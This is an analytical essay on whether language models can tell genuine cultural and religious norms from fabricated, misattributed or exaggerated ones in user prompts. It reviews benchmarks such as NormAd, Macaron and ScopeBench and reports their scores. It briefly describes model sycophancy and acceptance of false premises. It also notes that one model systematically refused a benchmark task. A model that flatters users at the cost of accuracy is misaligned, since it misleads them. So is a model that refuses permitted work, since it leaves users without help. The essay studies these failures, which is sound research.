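# Can language models detect false claims about cultural and religious norms in user prompts?

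## What makes a claim about a custom true or false

People who ask an AI assistant for advice often mention a custom or a religious rule, such as something that hosts in a country never do or that a faith allows. The assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, and the model has to produce an answer whether or not the custom exists. Some of the rules are real, while others are invented, hold somewhere else, or hold for fewer people than the user supposes. Researchers can test whether language models treat the real rules differently from the rest, but only after settling what would make a claim about such a rule true.

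Take a small request. A user who has just moved to Taipei is hosting a birthday dinner, expects a guest to hand over a wrapped present, and asks what to do with it. Before the question comes one sentence about local manners, in one of four versions:

- "In Taiwan, people generally don't open a gift in front of the person who gave it."
- "In Taiwan, the host taps a gift three times on the table before putting it away."
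- "In Taiwan, the host opens a gift straight away, to show enthusiasm."
- "In Taiwan, nobody ever opens a gift in front of the giver, and doing so ends friendships."

The sentence with "generally" states a *genuine norm*, one that the named community actually holds. Both the claim and its hedge match *Taiwanese Culture*, an entry in the Cultural Atlas, an online reference work on the site of the Australian broadcaster SBS. A checker needs only one reliable description of Taiwan to check the sentence.

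Tapping the gift is a *fabricated norm* because it was made up for the example and no known community holds it. Catching it is difficult because the checker has only its absence from the sources to go on. The Atlas covers Taiwanese gift-giving in a short list of bullet points, which leaves out many real customs too. Absence is stronger evidence against a custom when the sources are more complete. Suppose the checker starts by giving the custom a 50 per cent chance of being real. If the sources would mention 90 per cent of a country's real customs, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9 per cent. If they would mention only 20 per cent, it falls to just 44 per cent. (The figures are illustrative; nobody has measured this coverage.) So for a community that few people have written about, the right verdict on a strange custom is often "no record of it" rather than "false".

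Opening the present at once is a *misattributed norm*, meaning one that exists but that the speaker credits to the wrong country, religion, school or period. In many Western cultures it does show enthusiasm, according to Skritter's *DON'T OPEN IT NOW!* (2025), a blog post from a company that teaches Chinese characters. That is a weak source, but few Western readers will dispute the claim. A checker who asks only whether the custom exists will miss the error, because the claim is about whether a particular group follows it. Several groups can share a custom. The Cultural Atlas' *Malaysian Culture* also advises against opening a gift immediately or in front of the giver, so attributing Taiwan's norm of waiting to Malaysia would not be an error.

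The same sentence is also a *contradictory norm*, a claim that presents the reverse of a country's documented norm as that country's custom. The two labels overlap because "misattributed" describes where the mistake came from, while "contradictory" describes how the claim relates to the record. Contradictory norms are the easiest false claims to write and to mark, since one record is enough to show that they are false. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) used them for CultureLens, a test of how models handle cultural information.

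The version about ruined friendships is an *exaggerated norm*, which is a real norm stated as wider, stricter or more agreed upon than it is. It drops "generally" and adds a penalty. To catch that, a checker has to know how many people keep the custom, how strictly they keep it, and what happens to those who don't. Short etiquette entries seldom cover any of this. The Malaysian entry has "should not" where the Taiwanese one has "generally not", but this may be because Malaysians are stricter about presents or just because the entries had different writers.

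### What a norm claim asserts

How most people behave doesn't settle whether a community holds a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does but which is only a shared habit, because it doesn't depend on expecting others to do it. The entry also cites a study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who in a time of starvation hunted alone and went out of their way to avoid receiving gifts. An observer would have seen almost no reciprocal giving, but avoiding gifts makes sense only if the Ik still had a norm of reciprocity, which would have obliged them to return gifts when they no longer could.

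The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has a definition that handles both cases. For Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform on condition that they hold two beliefs:

- an *empirical expectation*, that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group conforms;
- a *normative expectation*, that a sufficiently large part of the group believes they ought to conform, and may sanction them if they don't.

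An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do, while a normative expectation is a belief about what others believe, which can differ from what anyone privately thinks. The dinner in Taipei therefore involves at least three separate facts: how many hosts leave presents wrapped, what hosts think other hosts do, and what hosts think people would hold against them. The user wants to know whether opening the present would count as rude, which depends mostly on the third.

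Asking a few locals for their own opinions may not reveal the norm. Bicchieri describes groups in which most members dislike a norm but see everyone else complying, conclude that the others approve, and so keep complying. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports an example from a study of landlords. All of those interviewed would have rented to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A poll of their private attitudes would have found no objection to unmarried tenants, even though the landlords believed such objections were common. When people's own attitudes conflict with what they think others expect, Bicchieri predicts that they will act on what they think others expect. A user who tells an assistant "my Taiwanese friends say they don't mind" may therefore be truthful and still be wrong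 about the norm.

Bicchieri also separates norms from *conventions*, which need only the empirical expectation. Her example is greeting strangers, which a population might do by bowing, shaking hands or joining the palms. If everyone else bows, a person who bows gets a payoff of 1. A person who holds out a hand gets 0, and the others lose only ε, an amount close to zero. That person looks uncouth, but the others have little reason to punish them. Breaking a norm, by contrast, harms the others noticeably. According to the Malaysian entry, the custom about presents is meant to prevent either side from losing face if the recipient dislikes the gift. That makes it closer to a norm than to a convention, at least in Malaysia. One way to exaggerate a custom is to attach the sanctions of a norm to a convention.

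Everyday wording also blurs the difference between permissions and duties. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, by Kelly, Westra and Setman, describes norms as rules that mark what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. "A host may leave a present wrapped" states a permission, meaning that no rule forbids it, while "A host must leave it wrapped" states a duty, which amounts to a ban on opening it. Where hosts do as they please, "may leave it wrapped" and "may open it" are both true, and "must" is false in either sentence. The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. A hundred hosts leaving presents wrapped doesn't establish a duty, since they could all be choosing to. If one host opens a present and nobody in the room reacts, that is some evidence against a duty.

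Writers easily slip from describing what people do to saying what they should do. In one CultureLens record for Indonesia, the documented norm is that people don't open gifts immediately on receiving them, but the answer that counts as correct is that the host *should* set the gift aside. This shift is probably harmless for birthday presents. Bicchieri thinks people have a general, ingrained tendency to move from what is to what ought to be. If a user starts with something that is permitted and gets advice that presents it as an obligation, the norm has been exaggerated even though nobody made anything up.

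### Why "in country X people do Y" is true only to a degree

Both of Bicchieri's expectations contain the phrase "a sufficiently large part", and she declines to put a number on it. Small groups with their own rules, such as a youth gang, and long-established norms like returning favours tend to have almost complete compliance. New norms, and ones that people regard as unimportant, survive a good deal of deviance; her example is the bride's white dress. People also differ in how many others they think follow a norm and in how many they would need to see following it before they conformed. There is therefore no natural cut-off between true and false claims about norms.

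Generalizing about a whole country makes this problem worse, because customs vary within it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of Taiwan's hosts are over fifty and 90 per cent of them leave presents wrapped, while only 50 per cent of the younger half do. The national figure is then 70 per cent, and "people in Taiwan generally don't open gifts in front of the giver" is a fair summary, but it is a poor guide for someone whose friends are all twenty-five. Customs can also vary by region and class, and these differences can combine, so a claim that is true of a country can be false of most people a given user will meet there. A user may also accurately describe what one district or family does in a sentence that is false of the country as a whole.

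Anthropologists have long objected to treating a country as a single culture, and some researchers who test language models now raise the same objection. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 cultural benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and criticised the practice of treating a nation state as a culture and a single annotator as its representative. They also describe a bias towards Western and urban populations. If they are right, some of the records a checker would compare a claim against are mildly exaggerated, because they present urban customs as national ones. Arif and colleagues treat their source's descriptions as cultural preferences rather than universal truths, because people vary within countries.

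Claims about norms are still meaningful and can be checked. Taiwan's diversity doesn't make the claim about tapping the gift three times even partly true. But whether a claim is true depends largely on its wording. "Many older people in Taiwan", "people in Taiwan generally" and "everyone in Taiwan" make three different claims, and a checker that returns the same verdict on all three fails to distinguish a genuine norm from an exaggerated one.

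### Customs with a false history

Users often defend a custom by saying that people have followed it for centuries. That historical claim can be false even when the custom is real. The standard work on this is *The Invention of Tradition*, edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger and first published in 1983. In the opening chapter, *Introduction*, cited here from the later online edition, Hobsbawm (2014) argues that traditions that seem old are often recent and sometimes invented. His main example is the pageantry of the British monarchy, which looks ancient but in its modern form dates from the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

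Hobsbawm applies the term both to practices that somebody formally set up, like the royal Christmas broadcast of 1932, and to practices that grew up within a few years without any clear author, like the rituals around the English football Cup Final. Tartan is another well-known example. According to Mclaughlan's magazine article *What Is the Invention of Tradition?* (2024), people have linked tartan to ancient Scottish culture only since the early nineteenth century.

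Suppose a user writes that Scots have worn clan tartans at weddings since antiquity and asks what a guest should wear. The date is wrong, but whether a guest at this wedding would look out of place without tartan depends on what the people there expect now. Bicchieri's definition doesn't mention origins. Under it, a norm exists for exactly as long as enough people hold the supporting beliefs. A checker is therefore wrong to reject the custom because its history is false, or to accept the history because the custom is still alive.

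Because a norm depends on what people currently believe, the truth of a claim about it can change. Norms can lapse, sometimes quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of smoking in public without asking, which went from ordinary to unacceptable. A user or reference book that describes the last generation's manners as today's attributes a norm to the wrong period, and a checker needs dated evidence to detect the error. A fabricated norm can also become real, so calling it "false" means that it is false at the time of asking. If enough hosts in Taipei came to believe that other hosts tap their presents, and that guests mind when they don't, tapping presents would become a norm.

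### Membership, tradition and motive

Courts sometimes face claims about customs. In a *cultural defence*, a party to a case argues that their culture explains what they did. Renteln, in *The Use and Abuse of the Cultural Defense*, notes that litigants use it to reduce a punishment, get an exemption from a policy, or increase damages. She thinks the defence is sound in principle but that people could easily abuse it. She proposes testing whether the person belongs to the group, whether the group has the tradition, and whether the tradition influenced the person when they acted.

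Each can be false while the others are true. If the guest in Taipei takes offence, the host might explain that Taiwanese people don't open presents in front of the giver. The host may not be Taiwanese, or may be Taiwanese but wrong about the custom. The host may also be Taiwanese and right about the custom, but have left the present wrapped only because they forgot about it.

The division is useful for thinking about language models because the three questions call for different evidence. Books and other people can confirm whether the group has the tradition. Membership and motive are facts about one person, and a model that sees only a typed message can seldom check them. Most requests don't require it to. Someone who asks what to do with a present needs the custom to be real but has no reason to prove their ancestry. Membership matters more when a user offers it as evidence ("I grew up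 there"), but even then it is only a reason to expect that the user knows the custom. In *Is It the Thought That Counts?*, from NASPA, an American association of student affairs staff, the writer recalls being taught as a child to accept gifts with both hands. This is good evidence of what one family taught, but much weaker evidence of how many other families did the same. The gap between facts about the person and facts about the tradition is wider still for religious claims, because a believer can be entirely sincere about a rule that the religion's own texts and authorities don't support.

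A claim can pass all three parts of the test and leave open whether the act was right. Bicchieri's example is honour killing, the murder of a relative, usually a woman, to remove a supposed stain on the family. In the communities she describes, it meets her full definition of a norm because people expect others to do it, believe that others expect it of them, and face ridicule and ostracism if they refuse. She also argues that the whole community might be better off without it, since a norm can persist even when everybody would gain from a different arrangement. Whether a custom exists and whether it is acceptable are therefore separate questions. A model can go wrong by denying that an ugly custom exists or by assuming that its existence justifies it.

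### Training knowledge and the prompt

A language model can draw on two sources when it answers the host in Taipei. The first is its *training knowledge*. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the real continuation more likely. The parameters come to reflect statements that recur in the text, which may well include something about gifts in Taiwan. The second source is the *prompt*, which is everything the model is given when it answers: the user's message, the earlier conversation, any instructions from the company that runs the service, and any documents that a search tool has fetched.

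The model computes each next word from its parameters and the prompt together. This procedure doesn't require it to compare the user's sentence about Taiwan with what it learned about Taiwan, although a model can write out such a comparison if its training has made that likely. Usually it is right to go with the prompt. If the user mentions that a guest is allergic to peanuts, the model has no knowledge from training that bears on this, and a model that argued would be useless. But a claim about a custom arrives in the same form as the claim about peanuts. Arif and colleagues point out that prompts contain cultural claims from users and retrieved documents, that these may be outdated, stereotyped or wrong, and that earlier studies found models often follow the prompt over their own knowledge. A bad answer about the present can therefore occur either because the model never learned the custom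 or because the prompt overrode what it had learned.

Two further terms describe how the override happens. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or affirm the user at the cost of accuracy. A *false premise* is an untrue assumption that a question takes for granted. "Do hosts in Taiwan tap a gift three times?" asks whether the fabricated norm is real. "Since hosts in Taiwan tap a gift three times, which hand should I use?" assumes that it is, and answering either "the right hand" or "the left hand" accepts the assumption. Sycophancy and false premises can occur separately, since a model can accept a false premise out of ignorance or flatter a user who has asked an open question.

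A model has *adopted* a norm when its answer recommends what the stated norm says. It has *resisted* when its answer keeps to the documented norm although the prompt states the contrary. Whether either response is good depends on which of the four sentences the user typed. A model's *discrimination* is how far its treatment of genuine norms differs from its treatment of false ones, and one simple measure of it is the gap between the two adoption rates. A model that adopts 95 per cent of genuine norms and 90 per cent of false ones has a gap of only five points. A model that doubted every custom would have a gap of zero, because it would doubt genuine customs as often as false ones.

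## What cultural benchmarks test, and why they seldom include false norms

Testing whether a model can tell genuine norms from false ones requires presenting both in the same way. Most cultural benchmarks contain only genuine norms. They measure whether a model knows a custom or can apply one supplied in the prompt, and a model can do both well and still accept a user's false claims about customs in Taiwan. NormAd is a useful example because one version of its task requires the model to assume that a given rule is true.

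### How NormAd works

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) was designed to measure "cultural adaptability", a model's ability to adjust its judgement to the cultural context in the prompt. Earlier tests measured knowledge by asking models direct questions, such as whether it is okay to eat with the left hand in India. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to turn etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas into 2,633 short stories about eating, visiting, gifts and basic manners. No story names a country, and each ends with the question of whether a character behaved acceptably. The right answer is "Yes" if the character followed the norm, "No" if the character broke it, and "Neutral" if the norm does not apply to what the character did.

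The model answers each story with three different amounts of context:

- *Rule of thumb:* the norm itself, with no country.
- *Country plus value:* the country and an abstract value behind the norm, such as hygiene in dining.
- *Country alone:* just the name.

In a story based on an Egyptian norm, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The right answer is "No", because under the rule of thumb it is correct to leave a small amount of food as a sign of abundance and appreciation. A model given this rule doesn't need to know anything about Egypt, only to notice that Michael left no food. The value, respect for the host's effort in preparing the meal, is less helpful because clearing one's plate looks respectful to anyone who doesn't know the custom. A model given only "Egypt" has to know the custom already.

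Suppose someone reverses the rule to say that one should finish everything. Michael has followed this rule, so the answer becomes "Yes". That answer is correct, because the prompt doesn't say where the rule holds, and it does hold in many homes. The reversed rule becomes false only when the prompt attributes it to Egypt. The table shows how two imaginary models answer when asked whether Michael behaved acceptably.

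| Rule in the prompt | Model that accepts every stated rule | Model that checks the rule against what it knows |
|---|---|---|
| "Leave a little food on your plate" (NormAd's version) | No | No |
| "Finish everything on your plate" | Yes | Yes |
| "In Egypt, finish everything on your plate" | Yes | No |

Only the last row separates the two models, and NormAd has no prompts of that kind. A model that accepts every stated rule can earn full marks on the rule-of-thumb version if it compares rules with stories correctly. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the benchmark's prompt, which requires the model to judge the action under the rule alone and "only align to the rule given". NormAd therefore rewards accepting the stated rule, and the same habit would lead a model to accept a false norm. So a high score is no evidence that a model can detect a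 false claim, though this isn't a defect in a test of adaptability.

### The scores in 2024 and 2026

In the original study, two graduate students who were shown the rule scored 95.6 per cent on a sample of 480 stories. GPT-4 scored 87.6 per cent, though it may have had an advantage because a version of it had written the stories. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, scored 81.8 per cent and Llama-2-70b-chat 71.3. Without the rule, the best models scored only 59 to 63 per cent when given the country and value, and 51 to 56 per cent when given the country alone. People given the country and value scored 91.6 per cent, but that figure comes from a small trial in which Indian, Chinese and South Korean students each judged 12 stories about their own country.

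Those model scores are now out of date. Singh and colleagues reran the benchmark on seven models, using a corrected release with 2,615 stories. Five were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models were given the rule, their accuracy ranged from 0.66 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.78. Gemini's 0.93 is close to the students' score, though the two sets of stories differ slightly.

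The remaining errors are very uneven. When given the rule of thumb, the seven models correctly answered an average of 92 per cent of the "Yes" stories, 92 per cent of the "No" stories and only 47 per cent of the "Neutral" ones. Rao and colleagues had seen their models do better on "Yes" than on "No" and suspected sycophancy. In the newer runs, that gap disappears when the models are given the rule but returns when they are given only the country (86 per cent for "Yes" against 66 for "No").

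In any case, this kind of agreement would differ from accepting a false norm. A model that wrongly answers "Yes" about Michael approves of what a character did, but the prompt contains no claim about Egypt for it to accept.

### Two judgements in one answer

Singh and colleagues argue that each answer NormAd scores combines two decisions: *applicability*, whether the norm bears on the action, and *conformity*, whether the action follows an applicable norm. In one of their examples, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The accompanying rule is to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes. Because the rule is irrelevant to anything Maria does, the right answer is "Neutral". GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly when given the rule, but answered "Yes" when given the country and a value, and "No" when given only the country. Mistral-7B answered "Yes" every time.

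To separate the two decisions, they wrote one prompt that asks only whether the norm bears on the action and another that asks only whether the action is acceptable. They scored both with *Youden's J*, a statistic from medical testing:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of "Neutral" stories for which the model correctly answers that the norm doesn't bear on the action. Specificity is the share of the other stories for which it correctly answers that the norm does. J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a perfect model gets 1, and a model whose answers are unrelated to the truth gets 0. Accuracy would be misleading here because 69.5 per cent of the stories involve a relevant norm. A model that called every norm relevant would have that accuracy, but its J would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

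The formula can also be written as sensitivity − (1 − specificity), which is how often a model gives a certain answer when that answer is right minus how often it gives the same answer when that answer is wrong. Discrimination is calculated the same way, as the gap between two adoption rates.

The means for the seven models were as follows (the middle value for conformity is an average of the separate results).

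| | Rule of thumb | Country plus value | Country alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original question | 0.784 | 0.612 | 0.546 |
| Share of "Neutral" stories answered correctly | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.048 |
| Applicability (J) | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Conformity (J) | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

As the context shrinks, scores for judging applicability fall almost to chance, while scores for judging conformity stay well above it. A model can have a J near zero because it treats norms as relevant in most stories, or because it dismisses them in most stories, whether or not they matter. Given only the country, GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly dismissed the country's norms as irrelevant in 12 per cent of the stories where they mattered, and its J of 0.11 implies that it rightly dismissed them in about 23 per cent of the rest. Mistral-7B dismissed them in 91 per cent of the stories where they mattered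 and in about 86 per cent of the rest.

Missing information in the prompts may explain part of the fall, so the fall should not be read as ignorance of other cultures. In the corrected release, the country that accompanies a "Neutral" story is incidental. For example, Maria's story came from Austria, but the prompt says Peru. Nobody could work out from "Peru" that the missing rule was about clothes. Singh and colleagues conclude that part of what the country-only version asks can't be answered from the prompt. They had no human scores for that version, so it isn't known how well people would do.

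The original prompt offers "Neither" as an answer without explaining it. When the prompt included the rule, adding a clause that defined "Neither" raised the share of "Neutral" stories that models got right from 0.47 to 0.80. A vague clause that only made "Neither" a permissible answer raised it to 0.66. Models seem more likely to reject the terms of a question when the prompt makes clear that they may. A test that offers only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" could therefore overstate a model's tendency to accept false norms.

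The small models also often called a rule irrelevant when the character had merely broken it. When shown the rule, they called it irrelevant 37.8 percentage points more often for "No" stories than for "Yes" stories, although it applies equally to both. The two commercial models had no such gap. Asking one of the small models, Gemma-4B, for a short written rationale before its answer reduced its gap from 56 points to 15. So when a weak model answers that a custom doesn't apply, the answer may only reflect disapproval of somebody's behaviour, which a researcher could easily mistake for detection of a false norm.

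### Why "Neutral" stories don't test misattribution

NormAd appears at first to contain misattributed norms. To write a "Neutral" story, Rao and colleagues took a norm from a different part of the world, using a map that groups countries by their answers to surveys about values. Putting a foreign norm in a local story seems similar to the mistake of the user who credits a Western custom to Taiwan.

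But the right answer depends on whether the norm is relevant, not on where it comes from. The rule about neat clothes would be irrelevant to Maria's greeting even if every Austrian followed it. If the model were given a foreign rule about greetings instead, it would have to judge Maria by that rule, because the rule would be relevant to her story.

The prompts also never pair a specific custom with a country, so they cannot attribute a custom to the wrong place. The rule-of-thumb version leaves out the country, and the country-only version leaves out the rule. The version that gives a country and a value comes closest, but "Peru" next to "personal presentation" is hardly a checkable claim. A model could label every "Neutral" story correctly without knowing any country's customs.

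### Benchmarks that contain false cultural statements

Other benchmarks contain false statements about customs, mostly as wrong options in multiple-choice questions. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tests knowledge of the Igbo, an ethnic group of south-eastern Nigeria. Of its 888 wrong options, 174 replace an Igbo practice with one from the Yoruba or the Hausa, two other large Nigerian groups. These misattributed norms are plausible, since a careless outsider might confuse the three groups, but each one appears next to the right answer, so a model can reject it by comparison.

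Models judge cultural norms much more accurately when they can compare options. *CultureForest* (2026), another benchmark based on the Cultural Atlas, presents the same scenarios in three formats: multiple choice, true/false and open-ended. When models picked the best of four options, all the leading ones scored above 90 per cent. When they had to judge each option true or false on its own, GPT-5.2 fell from 92 to 53 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 from 94 to 25. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counts a question as correct only if all four judgements are correct. A model that is right about each option 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 52 per cent of the time. Even so, 85 per cent on single statements is a considerably weaker result than 92 per cent on multiple choice, and the true/false format is closer to a user's message, which contains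 one claim and no alternatives.

True/false questions come closer to that situation. *CulturalBench* (2024) has 1,696 questions, each checked by five people, in both true/false and multiple-choice formats. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, scored 61.4 per cent, though this is weak evidence about current models. *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) derives its true/false items from multiple-choice questions. Local writers in 20 countries wrote these questions with wrong options that would be plausible within the same culture. Inserting the correct option into a sentence gives a true statement, and inserting a wrong one gives a false statement about the same matter. Only some of *Macaron*'s material is about customs; the rest covers subjects such as provinces, music and names.

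The pairing allows a stricter score, which counts a pair as correct only when a model gets both statements right. The 21 models averaged 65.8 per cent on single statements and 36.6 per cent on pairs. Open-weight models scored 56.6 and 18.2 per cent, so they did worse on pairs than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. These two scores imply that they gave the same verdict on the true and the false statement in about 77 per cent of pairs. They answered "true" only about 13 percentage points more often for true statements than for false ones. Commercial models that reason before answering did far better, with a gap of about 57 points, but they too gave matching verdicts on roughly a third of the pairs.

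*CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has four question types, one of which, "misleading", tests whether a model can spot stereotypes and misunderstandings. The researchers had a language model write these questions from cultural facts about China or the Spanish-speaking world. In one, an exchange student in Spain hears a friend's remark about family life and has to decide whether it is accurate, a common stereotype, partly correct or entirely incorrect. The official answer is "stereotype", because roles in modern families are more flexible. But one of the reference facts attached to the question is that women in Spain traditionally take primary responsibility for housework and children, which makes "partly correct" hard to rule out. The models did markedly worse on misleading questions about Spanish culture than on the other types, but some of those errors may be reasonable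 answers to questions like this one.

Among these benchmarks, *ScopeBench* comes closest to testing false norms. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,348 norms specific to communities in 49 countries and had GPT-5.5 write two false versions of each. One misattributes the norm to another country in the same region, and the other exaggerates it by presenting it as binding on everyone. A further 975 statements present a universal principle, such as the ban on torture, as merely local. Twenty-one models assessed the statements' accuracy without any hint that something was wrong. Excluding one model that systematically refused the task, they gave harmful answers in 29 to 51 per cent of cases, meaning that they accepted the error or noticed one but then gave further wrong guidance.

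Those rates are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, neighbouring countries often share customs. One of the benchmark's examples of a specific norm is the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, but Japanese etiquette has the same rule. If a statement moved the rule from China to Japan, it would be true but counted as false, and a model that accepted it would be wrongly marked down. Second, every statement in this part of the test is meant to be false, so a model that rejected all claims about foreign customs would score very well. The results therefore measure how often models catch errors, but not how often they would dispute a genuine norm.

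Liang and colleagues also report that six models correctly classified more than 97 per cent of norms as universal or specific, yet gave harmful answers to 40 to 42 per cent of the false statements. They interpret this as a split between knowledge and behaviour. A simpler explanation may be that a model can know a rule about chopsticks is local without knowing which country it belongs to.

### Judging a claim and taking it for granted

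All of these tests have the model judge a statement. A user who believes a false norm seldom asks for a judgement, and the difference is easiest to see with a single claim:

- "True or false: in Taiwan, the host opens a gift straight away."
- "In Taiwan the host opens a gift straight away, so what should I say while I'm unwrapping it?"

The judging question offers "false" as one of two answers, and its wording draws attention to whether the claim is true. The other question is about something else and has an easy answer that looks helpful (thank the guest, admire the present), so a model has to bring up the false claim unprompted to correct the user. A model that succeeds on the first question may therefore still fail on the second.

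The two questions also reveal different failures. A model that wrongly answers "true" to the first probably lacks the knowledge or is guessing. A model that accepts the premise of the second may lack the knowledge, or may have followed the prompt despite having it. Researchers need to ask both questions about the same norm to tell which has happened. They also need to ask both about a genuine norm, to catch models that dispute every premise.

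Some tests use false premises about cultures, though rarely about norms. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a thesis, lists questions that may lead models to give culturally harmful answers, such as what it is about Japanese culture that allows men to treat women as disposable objects, and what makes Spanish food so unappetizing. A model that answers either question as asked endorses the insult. But both questions are openly hostile, and a model could learn to push back on that tone without checking any facts. The claim about gifts in Taiwan is polite and plausible, and somebody might believe it in good faith. CultureLens, by Arif and colleagues, comes closer to testing false norms because it places contradictory norms in the prompt.

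### Why false norms are so rare

Benchmark designers seldom explain why they left something out, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. Five explanations seem worth testing against the benchmarks.

Designers commonly treat norms as given context. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a project on generating the norms that bear on a scene, explicitly instructs the model that writes its reference answers to treat the supplied norm as a fixed seed and not to "truth-check it". The model also may not add words like "common" or "customary" unless the source has them. This prevents exaggeration but does nothing about a norm that was false to begin with. The instructions are sensible because reference answers ought to match the annotations, but that reason mostly restates the practice of taking norms as given and does little to explain why benchmarks seldom include false ones.

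Dependence on one source may better explain why benchmarks seldom include false norms. NormAd and CultureForest take their norms from the Cultural Atlas, and CultureScope uses it among other sources. Designers who treat a source as the truth can't easily confirm that a custom is absent from a country. That would explain why fabricated norms are rare, but not why contradictory ones are, since the same source is enough to refute a contradictory norm. CultureLens shows that this can be done with the Atlas.

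Benchmarks may also seldom include false norms because people disagree about the answers. When Rao and colleagues paid workers to check 300 of their stories, the workers endorsed the rules, values and labels 84 per cent of the time on average, but agreed only moderately with one another. Reversing a norm that many people ignore produces a claim that is partly true. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing strict norms. *CultureForest* sorts norms by whether breaking them is ever acceptable and requires each question to include at least one that is never acceptable to break.

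Local knowledge costs money, too. Rao and colleagues checked only 300 stories for that reason, and Zhang and colleagues cite the expense of manual annotation as one reason for automating theirs. But the sums can be small. Elsetohy and colleagues paid their writers 9 dollars for every ten completed questions with translations, or about 1,800 dollars for the 1,977 questions in the final set. Three local checkers per country earned 8 dollars an hour. Even if all 60 had worked for five hours, their pay would have added only 2,400 dollars. These figures exclude researchers' time and platform fees, but cost alone can't have prevented anyone from adding a few hundred reversed norms. Cost is a more serious obstacle for fabricated norms, because three people who have never heard of a custom can't rule out that another district keeps it.

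The purpose of the tests probably explains most of the gap. Researchers worried that models were imposing Western habits on everybody, so they built benchmarks that reward models for adjusting to what they learn about the user's setting. By that standard, a model fails if it sets aside the rule in the prompt and falls back on its training. Even reversed norms can serve this purpose. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) took 15 real norms, removed any mention of a culture and reversed some of the behaviour they called for, so that "pay respect to seniors" became "pay respect to children". The aim was to see whether simulated agents adapt to unfamiliar rules. Since these rules belong to no real community, following them is never a mistake, just as in the middle row of the table about Michael's plate.

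### The anthropologists' objection and the case for adaptation

AlKhamissi and colleagues reviewed 20 benchmarks and criticise their designers for treating countries as cultures, assuming consensus where people disagree, reducing moral reasoning to survey scales and stripping situations of their context. They want benchmarks to record disputes as data and allow several "ground truths", so they would distrust any single answer key, whether the norms in the test were true or false.

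Their assessment of NormAd is uneven. They fault it for drawing on online platforms with a narrow range of users, although its source, the Cultural Atlas, relies on community interviews and expert review. They also list it among benchmarks that treat the majority vote as the right answer, but Rao and colleagues set each label before the story existed, and people checked only a sample afterwards. Their table of faults doesn't include equating countries with cultures among NormAd's faults, though that criticism fits it best. Rao and colleagues concede that the Atlas describes only the dominant narrative in each country.

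The general point holds despite these errors, and it limits what a test of false norms can show. If Egyptians disagree about whether to finish all the food on one's plate, a model that accepts a user's account of the custom hasn't obviously failed. But disagreement doesn't make every claim acceptable, and recording it would help identify exaggerated norms. For example, if a third of a benchmark's local respondents reject a custom, the claim that "everyone in Egypt does this" is false according to the benchmark's data.

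The objection also partly supports the designers who reward adaptation. If no reference work speaks for all Egyptians, a user in Cairo may be a better source on the dinner in question than the Atlas. Rao and colleagues argue that models should adapt to the preferences users provide and not impose norms on them, and they propose that future versions let users specify their own. They also caution that a model that adapts too eagerly may seem to be mimicking users to manipulate them, or may reinforce polarised views.

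This is a good reason to accept a user's statement that "in my family we always finish our plates". The user is the authority on that, and a model that cited the Atlas in reply would be both rude and wrong. The reason is much weaker when a user writes "Egyptians always finish their plates" before going to dinner at an Egyptian colleague's house, because the colleague's expectations matter there and adapting to the user's belief doesn't help the user. NormAd can't distinguish the two cases because its rules aren't attributed to anyone in particular. Adding the country's name to each rule and pairing the rule with a reversed copy would be enough to make its "Yes" and "No" stories test whether a model can distinguish them.

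## Whether models know the norms a claim must be checked against

A model can reject "In Egypt, finish everything on your plate" only if it has learned something about Egyptian table manners. To detect a norm attributed to the wrong country, it must also have learned how norms differ between countries. Testing this requires ratings of the same behaviour from many countries.

### Differences between societies

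The Global Study of Everyday Norms provides such ratings. In 2023 and 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies collectively rated 150 scenarios, each of which placed one of 15 behaviours, such as talking, kissing or arguing, in one of 10 situations. Ratings ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how well four models could predict each society's average rating of each scenario.

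| | Correlation within a society | Correlation between societies | Spread between societies, relative to the survey | Picks the stricter of two societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 61% |

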